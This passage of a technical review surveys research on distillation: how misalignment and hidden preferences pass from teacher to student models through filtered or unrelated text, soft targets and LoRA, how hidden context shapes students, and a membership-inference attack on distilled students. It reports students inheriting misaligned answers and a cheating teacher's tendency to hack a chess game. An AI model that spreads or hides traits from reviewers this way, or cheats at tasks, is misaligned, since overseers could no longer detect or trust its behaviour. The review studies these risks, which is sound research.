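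Text written by other models gave similar results. With a misaligned Qwen teacher, students gave misaligned answers 62.4% of the time when Qwen wrote the text, 59.9% when OLMo did and 58.9% when Llama did. The models that wrote the text had all been through the same harmful fine-tuning as the teacher, so Askin and colleagues also tried answers that the original, aligned model had written before any distillation. Transfer was about as strong as with the teacher's own text. For summarization teachers, for example, Qwen students reached 20.6% when trained on the aligned model's answers and 20.5% when trained on the teacher's.

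### Filtering what the student writes

In on-policy distillation, misalignment could spread simply because the student occasionally writes a harmful answer, the teacher gives it a high probability, and training makes such answers more common. To test this, Askin and colleagues used Gemini to score the student's answers during training and excluded any that failed the earlier thresholds from the weight updates. This left 80% to 85% of the answers.

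| Model | On-policy, filtered | On-policy, unfiltered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.6% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.6% | 36.8% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 33.8% | 34.4% |

Filtering made no appreciable difference, so the misalignment can spread without openly harmful answers in the training data. The loss shows how harmless answers could spread it. Suppose the student opens its answer to "Is my plan good?" with "It" 90% of the time and "Yes" 5% of the time, while the teacher still gives them probabilities of 0.50 and 0.45. If the filter removes every answer that begins with "Yes", the student trains only on the rest. For "It", the signal is $\ln(0.50/0.90) = -0.59$, which makes "It" less likely. Since the probabilities must add up to one, "Yes" becomes more likely, even though the student never trained on an answer that begins with it.

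### Reversing misalignment with an aligned teacher

The same methods can also reduce misalignment. Askin and colleagues started with students that harmful fine-tuning had already misaligned, then distilled the original chat model into them. On the 240 general questions, all three training methods lowered misalignment to about the original model's level.

They then replaced the general questions and answers with 800 examples from the harmful data that had misaligned the student, and used off-policy distillation. The table gives averages over advice and critique in medicine and finance.

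| Model | Before | After training on general questions | After training on harmful examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.3% | 0.4% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.1% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

The model learned to give dangerous advice when it was trained on harmful answers as hard labels. Training it to match an aligned teacher's probabilities, with the same kind of answers used only as inputs, helped it unlearn this behavior. An overseer who read the 800 examples would have expected the opposite.

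Qwen's results on harmful examples match Llama's results on general questions in all four test categories behind the averages. This looks like a copying error, so Llama's 3.3% is the safer evidence. Students realigned by the original Llama model gave misaligned answers only 0.4% of the time, which is odd because that model's own rate was 6.7% in the earlier experiment. The earlier tests used sport instead of finance, which may explain some of the gap.

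An aligned teacher restored alignment almost completely, whereas misaligned teachers passed on only part of their misalignment. Askin and colleagues suggest that the models' extensive earlier safety training may explain this difference. Realignment is also easy without a teacher's probabilities. In separate experiments, ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers from almost any of the 12 combinations brought misalignment close to zero. The aligned teacher's result with harmful examples is stronger evidence that the probabilities carry alignment, because nothing in those answers could have taught the student to be safe.

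### Adapters and shared starting weights

Askin and colleagues trained all these students with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and learns a small correction of limited rank for each weight matrix, here rank 32. LoRA can greatly increase this kind of transfer. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 lists of numbers from a teacher that had been told to love cats. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time after full fine-tuning, which can change all the weights, and 87% of the time after training with rank-1 LoRA. Blank and colleagues likewise found no transfer under full fine-tuning in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

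*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) states the strongest version of this objection in its title. It also reports that transfer peaks at an intermediate rank. Feng and colleagues found that the peak disappeared once they tuned the learning rate for each rank, and that transfer then fell steadily as the rank rose. Full fine-tuning also transferred the preference in their experiments, but it took far more data. Tang and colleagues obtained transfer under full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M. So LoRA amplifies the effect but isn't necessary for it. These tests used number lists as hard labels, and the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning may be different when a student learns from a teacher's probabilities on ordinary text. But a developer who updates all the weights could well see less misalignment from 1,200 answers than Askin and colleagues did.

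In Askin and colleagues' distillation experiments, every student and the teacher that supplied its probabilities also started from the same weights, even when a model from another family wrote the text. The high transfer rates therefore apply to closely related models.

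## Which probabilities carry a trait, and between which models

Askin and colleagues found that a student's misalignment follows the model that supplies the probabilities. But a soft target contains tens of thousands of probabilities, and their experiments do not show which ones matter. Tang and colleagues studied this using harmless preferences, mostly for animals. A preference for bears is easier to trace than misalignment, because researchers can find the token "bear" in a soft target and delete it. Much of the preference reached the student through the probability of the animal's own name, even after filtering had removed the animal from the training text.

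### A preference learned from web text

In the on-policy experiment described earlier, the teacher learned its preference for bears from about 8,000 synthetic documents that mention in passing how much people love them. Its probability of "bear" after prompts such as "My favorite animal species is the" rose from 0.1% to 27.6%. The control students learned from a placebo teacher, which was fine-tuned on similar documents with a neutral detail in place of the animal, such as a model lighthouse on a shelf. Any difference between a student and its control is therefore not just an effect of learning from a fine-tuned model.

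The student generates up to 128 tokens that continue the first 64 tokens of an ordinary document, such as a web page or Wikipedia article. A filter discards continuations that mention an animal. With 20,000 to 60,000 continuations, the median student gave its teacher's favourite animal a probability 16 to 43 percentage points higher than its control did, depending on the animal.

As the students picked up the preference, they started writing about the animal. The filter removed about 25% of their continuations, compared with 4% of the controls'. A judge model still found references to the animal in 0.29% of the students' texts that passed, compared with 0.09% of the controls'. These references cannot explain the transfer, because it also happened in a version of the experiment where the student and its control trained on the same filtered text from real documents. Every student still came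 to prefer bears more than its control did. The inputs were identical, so the difference must have come from the targets.

The earlier result that a few hundred distinct texts give about 90% as much transfer as 20,000 also comes from training on real text. Tang and colleagues always trained on 20,000 sequences but drew them from between 64 and 20,000 distinct texts, so with 300 texts, each one appears about 67 times. So few texts probably work this well because each comes with up to 128 full distributions, and the student needs many steps to match them.

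### Keeping only the most probable tokens

Developers often save space by storing only a teacher's most probable tokens, which discards nearly all of the distribution. Tang and colleagues found that this can strengthen the transfer of a hidden preference. The bear preference transferred for every number of tokens that gave a usable student, and transfer peaked when the loss kept only the top 5 to 30 of the 50,304 tokens.

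One reason may be that truncation makes the student give each retained token more probability than the teacher does, as the gradient derived earlier shows. If the top ten tokens hold 60% of the probability and "bear" has 6%, the student learns to give "bear" 10%. Fine-tuning had also made "bear" far more likely to be among those ten. Tokens related to the animal appeared in the teacher's top ten more than a hundred times as often as in the original model's, although most of the changes to the top ten involved other words.

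Truncation also damaged the students. With a Pythia-160M teacher and a 410-million-parameter student, the student's perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose to 1.7 times its original value with the full vocabulary and 3.1 times with one token. When teacher and student were both Pythia-160M, training on one token damaged the students so much that the researchers excluded them. But a moderate cutoff can look harmless on benchmarks. Ghita and Desai's students kept their scores with 15 tokens, which is within the range where Tang and colleagues found the most transfer.

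### Deleting the animal's name

To find out how much of the preference depends on the name itself, Tang and colleagues deleted 43 tokens from the loss. These covered ten animals in the singular and plural, with and without a capital letter or a leading space. They removed the tokens from both models' outputs before the softmax, so the loss no longer depended directly on the student's predictions for them.

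When teacher and student were the same model and the targets kept only the top ten tokens, deletion cut transfer sharply but not to zero. Related words such as "cub" and "grizzly" were not among the 43 deleted tokens, so they may account for some of the remaining transfer. Preferences for trees and colours mostly followed the same pattern. The researchers tested deletion only with truncated targets, so the name may account for a different share of transfer when the full vocabulary is used.

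A document about train timetables can teach a student to love bears because the teacher gives "bear" a little extra probability at many positions where another word appears. Nobody can see those probabilities by reading the document. Misalignment is harder to delete by removing a short list of tokens, because reckless medical advice uses the same words as careful advice.

### Preferences carried by number frequencies

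In Tang and colleagues' hard-label experiments, the teacher learned its preference from 50 short statements about a favourite animal and then continued lists of random three-digit numbers. Students trained on 10,000 of these continuations, which contained no animal names.

To test whether the order of the numbers mattered or only how often each one appeared, the researchers counted how often each number came first in the teacher's continuations. They then replaced every number in lists written by the original model with an independent draw from those counts. Across four animals and three versions of Pythia-160M, these artificial lists produced 40% to 92% as much transfer as the teacher's own lists. In four OLMo models with a billion parameters, they produced only 5% to 36%.

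Transfer also depends on which numbers are frequent. When Tang and colleagues kept the set of frequencies but reassigned them among numbers with the same digit count, transfer fell to nearly the control level in five of six comparisons.

The Pythia percentages may overstate the effect of frequencies. Those teachers had learned to stop early and wrote an average of only 1.0 to 1.2 numbers per list, so there was little order to destroy. The artificial lists had about ten numbers each, which gave the student more draws from the same counts. When the researchers shortened the artificial lists to one number, the share of the dog preference that survived in the final Pythia-160M fell from 62% to 29%. However, list length does not obviously explain the difference between the model families, because the strongest OLMo teachers also wrote mostly one number per list.

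### What the teacher and student need to share

Earlier work had suggested that transfer through numbers requires the teacher and student to come from the same model. To test this, Tang and colleagues varied the models' random weights before pretraining, the order or source of their pretraining text, their size and their architecture. Some released Pythia models that supposedly had different initial weights turned out to have the original model's weights after the first training step, so the researchers had to train replacements to separate the effects of initial weights and data order.

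Each student was trained many times, with different combinations of settings. The table counts the runs in which the student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control did for the same pair of models and the same animal. The last two columns describe only those runs.

| What teacher and student share | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs (points) | Largest rise (points) |
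| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Pythia** | | | |
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Initial weights, not data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Data order, not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| **OLMo** | | | |
| Same pretrained model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| Initial weights, not training text | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| Training text, not initial weights | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
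| Neither | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| **Other pairs** | | | |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

This selection is a good way to establish that transfer exists. For Pythia models that share neither initial weights nor data order, 5,010 runs beat every control, whereas chance would produce more than 586 only 5% of the time. But the selection measures the typical effect poorly, because it leaves out 81% of the runs in that row and only 3% of those in the same-model row, so the medians of 35.3 and 0.8 understate how much better transfer works within one model.

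Comparisons that use all the runs give the same ranking. For the dog preference in Pythia, the average rise was 45 points larger when teacher and student were the same model than when they shared neither initial weights nor data order. Sharing only the initial weights added about 7 points, and sharing only data order had no measurable effect. In OLMo, sharing initial weights made no detectable difference.

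These results fit the first-order argument from the digit experiments, which applies when teacher and student have the same weights just before the teacher learns its trait. Two models pretrained from the same random weights, but on the data in a different order, no longer meet that condition.

With soft targets, it mattered much less whether the teacher and student shared a model. Whichever of these properties the Pythia models shared, every student had a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than its control did, and same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. The bear preference also transferred in 26 of 30 pairings of models that differed in size or family. In 13 of the 30, the student acquired more of the preference than it did from a teacher made from its own base model.

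The animal's name probably accounts for much of this difference. "Bear" has the same meaning and vocabulary position in both models, so a student can learn from its probability without sharing the teacher's weights. When Tang and colleagues deleted the animal names, almost none of the preference passed from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M, but some still passed when Pythia-160M taught a copy of itself. This suggests that the name can carry the preference between different models, and that whatever else carries it works mainly between copies of the same model.

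Transfer also depends on which model is the teacher. With soft targets, Pythia-160M passed the preference to every larger Pythia model tested but acquired little from any of them. In the number experiments, the researchers paired 13 saved versions of Pythia-160M from different points in its pretraining. They could describe transfer from version $t$ to version $s$ quite well as a product:

$$M_{ts} \approx a_t \, b_s$$

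Here $a_t$ measures how well a version of the model transmits a preference as the teacher, and $b_s$ measures how readily a version acquires one as the student. The product $a_t b_s$ explained 85% to 97% of the variation across animals and variants of the model. A single failed transfer therefore does not show whether the teacher or the student was responsible, and the same teacher may succeed with another student.

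### A few decisive tokens

Researchers disagree about how numbers can carry a preference. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the signal to a small fraction of the tokens, at positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different tokens. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* recounts that masking those tokens during training eliminated the effect.

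The update rule almost guarantees a weak version of this idea, because a soft target changes the student only through $q - p$, which is zero wherever teacher and student agree. The stronger version, in which the signal depends on particular choices in particular contexts, does not fit the Pythia results. Tang and colleagues' artificial lists had the right frequencies but ignored context, and they still transmitted much of the preference. The stronger version fits better in OLMo, where most of the effect disappeared, and in larger chat models, where shuffling the teacher's numbers among its answers sharply reduced transfer.

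### A steering vector

Blank and colleagues propose that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal activations. For each teacher, they computed a vector as the average difference between its activations under a prompt such as "You love cats" and under a neutral prompt. Training on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction as that vector.

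When they also removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, its students acquired almost none of the preference. When they cancelled the corresponding shift in a trained student, more than half of the acquired behaviour disappeared. Across 16 animals, a preference usually transferred if adding its vector to the original model made that model prefer the animal. Neither the vector nor the training had an effect for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs.

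The vector predicted less in Tang and colleagues' experiments. Among 102 Pythia teachers that preferred dogs, the effect of a teacher's vector correlated strongly with transfer (0.80). After Tang and colleagues accounted for how strongly each teacher preferred dogs, the correlation was about −0.1 and indistinguishable from zero. The vector therefore added little to the strength of the teacher's preference, which is much easier to measure. This does not refute Blank and colleagues, who compared different animals rather than different teachers with the same favourite.

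*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) challenges the vector account more directly. Hadley and Gultepe gave some teachers a preference with a steering vector and others with a prompt. Students of the steered teachers learned a shift that closely matched the vector, at the layer where the researchers had added it. Students of the prompted teachers acquired the preference at least as well without learning such a shift. However, Hadley and Gultepe compared both groups with a vector computed from requests like "Tell me about cats", whereas Blank and colleagues computed theirs from the prompt that created the preference, so the students of the prompted teachers may have learned a different vector. But Hadley and Gultepe also failed to train a steering vector directly on the prompted teachers' numbers, which is harder to reconcile with the vector account.

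Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, compared several possible explanations by measuring how each teacher changed its student's preferences for 30 related traits. A teacher that favoured emerald, for example, could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". Steering with the teacher's prompt vector predicted the pattern of changes fairly well, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.81 across 12 settings. Correlations were −0.13 to 0.44 for two measures based on token entanglement, the idea that raising the probability of a number such as 087 also raises that of an unrelated word such as "owl".

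### Accidental structure in the weights

Hadley and Gultepe argue that a preference for owls changes which numbers a model writes because of an accident of the model's weights, with no meaningful association between owls and those numbers. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. If transfer relied on meaningful associations, such as cats having nine lives, they reasoned that the noise should weaken it. Instead, transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B.

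This would also explain why numbers carry a trait so much better within one model, since another model would have different accidents. Tang and colleagues detected transfer between separately trained models, which fits this explanation less well, although most of those effects were small.

Hadley and Gultepe go further and compare the teacher to a random network, in which prompts about lions and tigers need not produce similar numbers. Zhao and Zhong's results are evidence against this comparison. In all 30 of their conditions, transfer was stronger between related traits than unrelated ones, and teachers with similar effects on their students also tended to shift the number probabilities in similar ways. The link between an animal and particular numbers can still be accidental, because lions and tigers have similar representations inside the model, and even a meaningless mapping can turn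 similar representations into similar numbers.

### The dispute over LoRA

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes transfer to the restricted updates that LoRA makes. It reports that transfer does not appear under full fine-tuning and is fragile even with LoRA. A Qwen student trained with its default system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when the same prompt was present and in 12.9% when the prompt was empty, close to the original model's 8.9%. For two other animals, applying the learned update only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt recovered most of the effect.

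Tang and colleagues' full fine-tuning results show that the optimizer matters too. They trained Pythia-160M on 10,000 lists from a teacher that preferred dogs or lions and tried a range of learning rates for each method.

| Weights that training can change | AdamW optimizer | Plain gradient descent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LoRA correction only | Transfer | Transfer at least as strong |
| All weights | No transfer at any of eight learning rates | Transfer, but weaker than with LoRA |

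The result in the bottom right cell contradicts the claim that transfer requires LoRA. The result in the top right cell contradicts Blank and colleagues' claim that transfer requires an adaptive optimizer such as AdamW, which rescales the update for each weight. Plain gradient descent needed a learning rate several hundred times higher, so a researcher who tried only ordinary values could easily have missed the effect.

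The bottom left cell is the combination a developer is most likely to use when updating all the weights, and it did not pass on the preference. AdamW still changed the model, and could damage its general predictions as much as plain gradient descent did. Adaptive optimizers do not always prevent transfer under full fine-tuning, however. Tang and colleagues cite Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), who found transfer with Adam when the teachers' preference came from an added steering vector.

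Over 20 epochs, the students that acquired the preference also became much worse at predicting ordinary text, with a loss about 1 to 4 nats higher.

### Learned skills

A prompt can give a model a preference for owls. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether unrelated data can also transmit something a prompt cannot produce. They fine-tuned a large language model, the teacher, to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights from four input numbers. The teacher then continued lists of words and answered general instructions. The researchers removed text containing digits or words from the task, and deleted such tokens from the soft targets.

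A student that matched the teacher's 32 most probable tokens explained 38% of the variance in the random network's outputs. The teacher explained 92%, and the best linear formula explained 27%. A student trained on the teacher's sampled tokens learned to answer with four numbers but explained none of the variance. The deletion covered digits, so the first student could not have learned from answers in the soft targets.

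Other skills and habits did pass through sampled tokens. Accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after the student trained on a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated questions. Another teacher was trained to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on its probabilities for 90,000 number lists answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names. Students trained on sampled tokens reached 17.0% but needed 4.5 million lists. In a chess environment where the only way to win was to cheat, students trained on a cheating teacher's probabilities for number lists tried to hack the game in 58.3% of episodes, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

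Results from Dubiński and colleagues make it less likely that a single steering vector explains all transfer. They trained a vector directly on the random-network task, and it did as well as the student on ordinary test inputs. On inputs halfway between the whole numbers used in training, it explained 11% of the variance, while the student explained 29%. They added the vector at one layer and one token position, so a combination of several vectors might do better.

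In all the successful experiments, teacher and student came from the same base model. A Nemotron model trained on the letter-counting teacher's answers had an accuracy of 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

### Which explanations are compatible

Several of these accounts address different questions, so they can all be true. An accidental link in the weights could make a teacher with a preference for owls more likely to produce certain numbers. Those numbers could be concentrated at a few positions, and a student could reproduce them by learning a steering vector. LoRA would help because its restricted updates make such a simple change easier to learn than the details of thousands of lists.

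The stronger claims about transfer conflict with one another. Transfer cannot be purely a LoRA artifact if it also occurs when training updates every weight. It also cannot always depend on the order of the numbers, since their frequencies alone accounted for much of it in Pythia. A single vector may be enough to transfer a favourite animal, but so far it has not reproduced everything students learned about the random network.

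None of these accounts is needed to explain the part of soft-label transfer that occurs through the animal's name. The teacher's preference appears directly in the targets as extra probability on "bear", and the student learns it in the ordinary way. It is therefore risky to apply conclusions from number lists to distillation from probabilities. Using a student from a different model family greatly weakens transfer through numbers, but in Tang and colleagues' soft-label experiments it often made no difference.

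## Teachers that see text the student is never shown

A teacher and its student can be the same model, because a model gives different probabilities when its prompt contains extra text, such as a system prompt, a list of principles or the solution to a problem. In context distillation, a developer puts that text in the teacher's input but not the student's. If the teacher only supplies probabilities as targets and writes none of the training text, the extra text can affect the student only through those targets.

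### One position worked by hand

Let $x$ be the question, $r$ the extra text and $y_{<t}$ the response so far. The teacher's distribution depends on all three and the student's on only two:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\cdot \mid x, r, y_{<t}) \parallel p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Suppose the question is "Is my plan good?" and $r$ is a system prompt instructing the model to mention problems before praising anything. The table gives invented probabilities for the first token.

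| First token | Student, without $r$ | Teacher, with $r$ | $q - p$ | $q \ln(q/p)$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.40 | −0.22 |
| It | 0.30 | 0.70 | +0.40 | +0.59 |
| All others | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The loss here is 0.37, and the update makes "It" more likely and "Yes" less likely. If teacher and student are the same model, deleting $r$ makes the two distributions identical and the loss zero, so at the start of training the whole signal comes from the hidden text.

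Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of these methods, describe the signal for each token as the pointwise mutual information between that token and the hidden text. Bayes' rule shows what this means. If the model's probabilities with and without $r$ are consistent with each other, then for any token $v$

$$\ln \frac{q(v \mid x, r, y_{<t})}{p(v \mid x, y_{<t})} = \ln \frac{P(r \mid x, y_{<t}, v)}{P(r \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

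A response that opens with "It" makes this system prompt $0.70/0.30 = 2.3$ times as probable, so training pushes the student towards tokens that are evidence for the hidden text.

How closely the student can match its teacher depends on whether $r$ varies. A system prompt that stays the same for every question is no obstacle, since the student can learn to behave as if the prompt were always there. A reference solution changes with each problem. A student that cannot predict $r$ does best by averaging over the texts the teacher might have read:

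$$p^*(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[q(v \mid x, r, y_{<t})\big]$$

The student can beat this average only by memorizing which hidden text went with which question.

### From system prompts to reference solutions

Askell and colleagues at Anthropic introduced context distillation in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They gave the teacher, but not the student, a prompt of fourteen conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. The student learned to match the teacher's probabilities on text from a large general corpus, so its inputs need not have contained any such conversations.

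Context distillation trains a model to respond as if it had read the prompt, which differs from fine-tuning on the prompt itself. A model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next, while a model fine-tuned on that list predicts more lists like it but does not start at 64. In larger models, context distillation reduced toxic output about as much as the prompt did. Contractors preferred the prompted model to the distilled one only about 53% of the time, so the student had learned most of the assistant's manner.

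In *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), Snell, Klein and Zhong also hid the teacher's scratchpad reasoning from the student, which they trained to give the final answer directly. For deliberative alignment, published in December 2024, OpenAI put written safety policies in a model's prompt and had it reason about them before answering. OpenAI then trained on the reasoning and answers with the policies removed from the prompt. The reasoning refers to the policies, so someone who read the training text could recover parts of the policies.

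In most 2026 methods, the student writes the text it is trained on. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) distilled a medical system prompt and a safety prompt this way in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*. In the on-policy self-distillation that Zhao and colleagues developed for mathematics, the student receives a problem and writes an attempt. The teacher, a frozen copy of the same model, receives the problem, a reference solution and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. It only supplies probabilities for the student's attempt and writes nothing itself. Researchers call the solution "privileged information" because only the teacher has it.

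Qwen3-1.7B averaged 37.1% on three mathematics contests before training. Its average was 35.8% after ordinary fine-tuning on solutions and 42.5% after training with the same solutions hidden in the teacher's prompt instead.

### How much a reference solution adds

To test whether the student had learned from the solutions, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, changed or removed the hidden text while keeping the problems the same. The table shows how much Qwen3-1.7B improved on new problems after 100 steps.

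| What the teacher read besides the problem | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1.80 |
| The answer to a different problem | 1.67 |
| The correct answer | 2.41 |
| A polished solution | 3.10 |
| A full reasoning trace | 2.38 |

More than half of the largest gain appeared even when the teacher saw no reference. The student could still learn from this teacher because the teacher ran in thinking mode, in which Qwen3 reasons at length before answering, while the student answered directly during training. The polished solution added another 1.3 points, but this was not statistically significant after correcting for testing six kinds of reference. In another model, SmolLM3-3B, full traces added 2.0 points at step 50. When the students trained on long thinking-mode attempts instead of direct answers, the same references were associated with drops in score in both models.

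*Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a teacher given the correct solution with one given a solution to a random other problem, to see which tokens the hidden text affects. When both solutions appreciably shifted a token's log-probability, they shifted it in the same direction 91% to 96% of the time. The largest shifts were in words such as "maybe", "however" and "wait". Seeing a worked solution made the model less likely to reconsider, even when the solution was irrelevant.

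Students that copied this did worse. When He and colleagues minimized the loss above directly, Qwen3-1.7B's responses shrank from about 3,900 tokens to 2,500, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME contest fell from 14.8% to 9.4%. Even a stronger teacher, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, produced a worse student when it had the solutions. That student averaged 51.2% over seven benchmarks, compared with 53.6% when the teacher did not have them.

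Why, then, did self-distillation help in other experiments? He and colleagues point to the way its loss limits each token's contribution. Zhao and colleagues had added this cap because words of style were drowning out the mathematics. Once a token's contribution exceeds the cap, the teacher's probability for it no longer affects the gradient. The student then moves towards a different target:

$$\tilde q_i = \begin{cases} Q\,p_i & \text{if token } i \text{ is over the cap} \\ q_i + Q\,p_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

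where $Q$ is the teacher's total probability for the capped tokens. In the invented example only "It" is over the cap, so $Q = 0.70$. The target for "It" becomes $0.70 \times 0.30 = 0.21$, and for "Yes" it becomes $0.20 + 0.70 \times 0.60 = 0.62$. The teacher gave "It" 0.70, yet training now lowers it from 0.30. A person who had the hidden prompt and all the teacher's probabilities, but not the details of the loss, would predict the wrong direction.

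He and colleagues then deliberately reversed the direction, using a target proportional to $p^2/q$. Qwen3-4B rose from 23.1% to as much as 67.1% on AIME 2024. At a fixed strength of reversal, accuracy peaked at 55.8% when the teacher was given the right solutions and reached 60.4% when it was given irrelevant ones. These models ran with thinking mode off. Zhao and colleagues report 74.9% for the untrained Qwen3-4B with thinking mode on, under somewhat different test settings, so the training probably recovered an ability the model already had. He and colleagues also used a far lower cap than Zhang and colleagues ($10^{-7}$ against 0.05), so their account may not explain every gain from self-distillation.

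For alignment, the drop in expressed uncertainty may matter more than the contest scores. The teacher's confidence is based on a solution in its input, but the student can learn to be confident without seeing one. Robert and Qader describe work by Kim and colleagues in which students of teachers given too much information expressed less uncertainty and did much worse outside the training domain.

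### Skills pass more easily than facts

The experiments with solutions cannot separate facts from ways of using them. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, separated the two with artificial arithmetic. Their teachers had learned the extra material by fine-tuning, not from hidden text, and received the same input as the student. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) calls this arrangement information-symmetric.

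Each "fact" was a table that assigned a random digit to every pair of digits, so nobody could infer one entry from the others. The "skill" was doing branching calculations, in which the model must keep one result while computing another and then combine the two. Each student began with 20 tables and could do only straight chains of operations. One teacher knew five more tables, and another could also do branching calculations. The students wrote attempts and learned by reverse KL.

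Averaged over four models, students of the skilled teacher solved 79.10% of calculations with branching patterns that neither model had trained on, compared with 0.72% for a control. Students of the teacher with extra tables correctly answered 13.12% of single questions about those tables and 0.54% of chains that used only those tables. They kept the format of the calculation but filled in wrong numbers.

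The cause was mostly the direction of the divergence. With forward KL instead, Qwen3-4B answered 54.10% of the questions about new facts correctly, up from 10.95%, and Gemma-2-2B answered 94.10%, up from 32.95%. Reverse KL multiplies each token's gradient by the student's own probability for it:

$$\frac{\partial D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel q)}{\partial z_i} = p_i\left(\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i} - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel q)\right)$$

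Suppose there are two possible answers, and the student gives the right one a probability of 0.001 while the teacher gives it 0.99. The gradient that raises the right answer's logit has size 0.989 under forward KL but only 0.011 under reverse KL. Reverse KL therefore hardly corrects the student, because the student puts almost all its probability on the wrong answer.

A test with real questions gave a similar result. Tang and Yang fine-tuned a teacher on 809 questions about events of 2026, and it then answered 84.55% of them correctly. Its student practised on the same questions under reverse KL, and its accuracy fell from 11.25% to 9.64%. With a mathematics teacher, a student improved from 17.41% to 23.88% on new problems.

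The paper's title is therefore too broad, as its forward-KL results show. Other developers use hidden documents to teach facts. In *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024), the teacher reads a document and the student matches the teacher's full distributions on questions and answers about it. *RoDeL* (2026) describes storing a document in a small adapter in the same way. There the teacher writes the answers, so the facts also appear in the training text.

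### Learning from a teacher that fails the problems

If skills pass more easily than facts, a teacher might be useful even on problems it gets wrong. In *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) paired each of two students with two teachers, again without hidden text. They made one set of 7,000 problems that both teachers solved and another that neither solved. The table shows the change in average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

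| Student | Teacher | Neither teacher solved (points) | Both solved (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B | +6.1 | +4.4 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B-RL-Math | +13.7 | +13.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | +1.2 | +0.2 |

JustRL-1.5B and Qwen3-4B-RL-Math had gone through extra reinforcement learning, and they helped equally well on problems they could not solve. ("Could not solve" means that one sampled attempt failed, so some of these problems may have been within reach.)

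Yang and colleagues attribute the gains partly to the shape of the teacher's uncertainty, meaning the sequence of entropies of its next-token distributions along a response. High entropy marks a place where several continuations remain open. To test whether this shape has an effect of its own, they took one model's logits $z_t$ and chose a temperature $T_t$ at each position so that the entropy matched another model's:

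$$H\big(\mathrm{softmax}(z_t / T_t)\big) = H_t^{\text{other}}$$

At a temperature of 5.4, for example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for two tokens at a position might become 0.6 and 0.4, but the tokens keep the same ranking.

In one test, the student, R1-Distill-1.5B, learned from a teacher that combined the student's own token preferences with JustRL's entropies. Without JustRL's entropies, this teacher would have been identical to the student and taught it nothing. The student gained 2.2 points in 100 steps, compared with 4.8 when JustRL itself was the teacher. In the opposite test, a successful teacher kept most of its benefit without its own entropy shape, so its token preferences also matter. All the tests were in mathematics, with teachers of at most 8 billion parameters.

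A student can learn where to hesitate from a teacher that never reaches the right answer. This fits He and colleagues' finding that a solution in the teacher's prompt mainly changes how much the teacher hesitates. In both cases, checking whether the teacher's answers are correct would miss most of what the student learns.

### Traces of particular records

Students memorize as well as average over hidden texts, so they can retain traces of a single text. *Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker who already has a record can tell if it was in the training set, which is called membership inference. A record is a question together with the reference answer that only the teacher read, such as a medical case with a confidential annotation.

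The attacker samples eight responses from the student, with the question and the reference answer both in the prompt. Eight comparison models, trained in the same way on other records, then score every token, and so does the student. For this step the models receive only the question and the response so far. The gap at each token is

$$d_t = \ln p_{\text{student}}(y_t) - \max_k \ln p_k(y_t)$$

A positive gap means the student assigns the token a higher probability than every comparison model does. The final score averages the gaps, with negative ones multiplied by 0.04.

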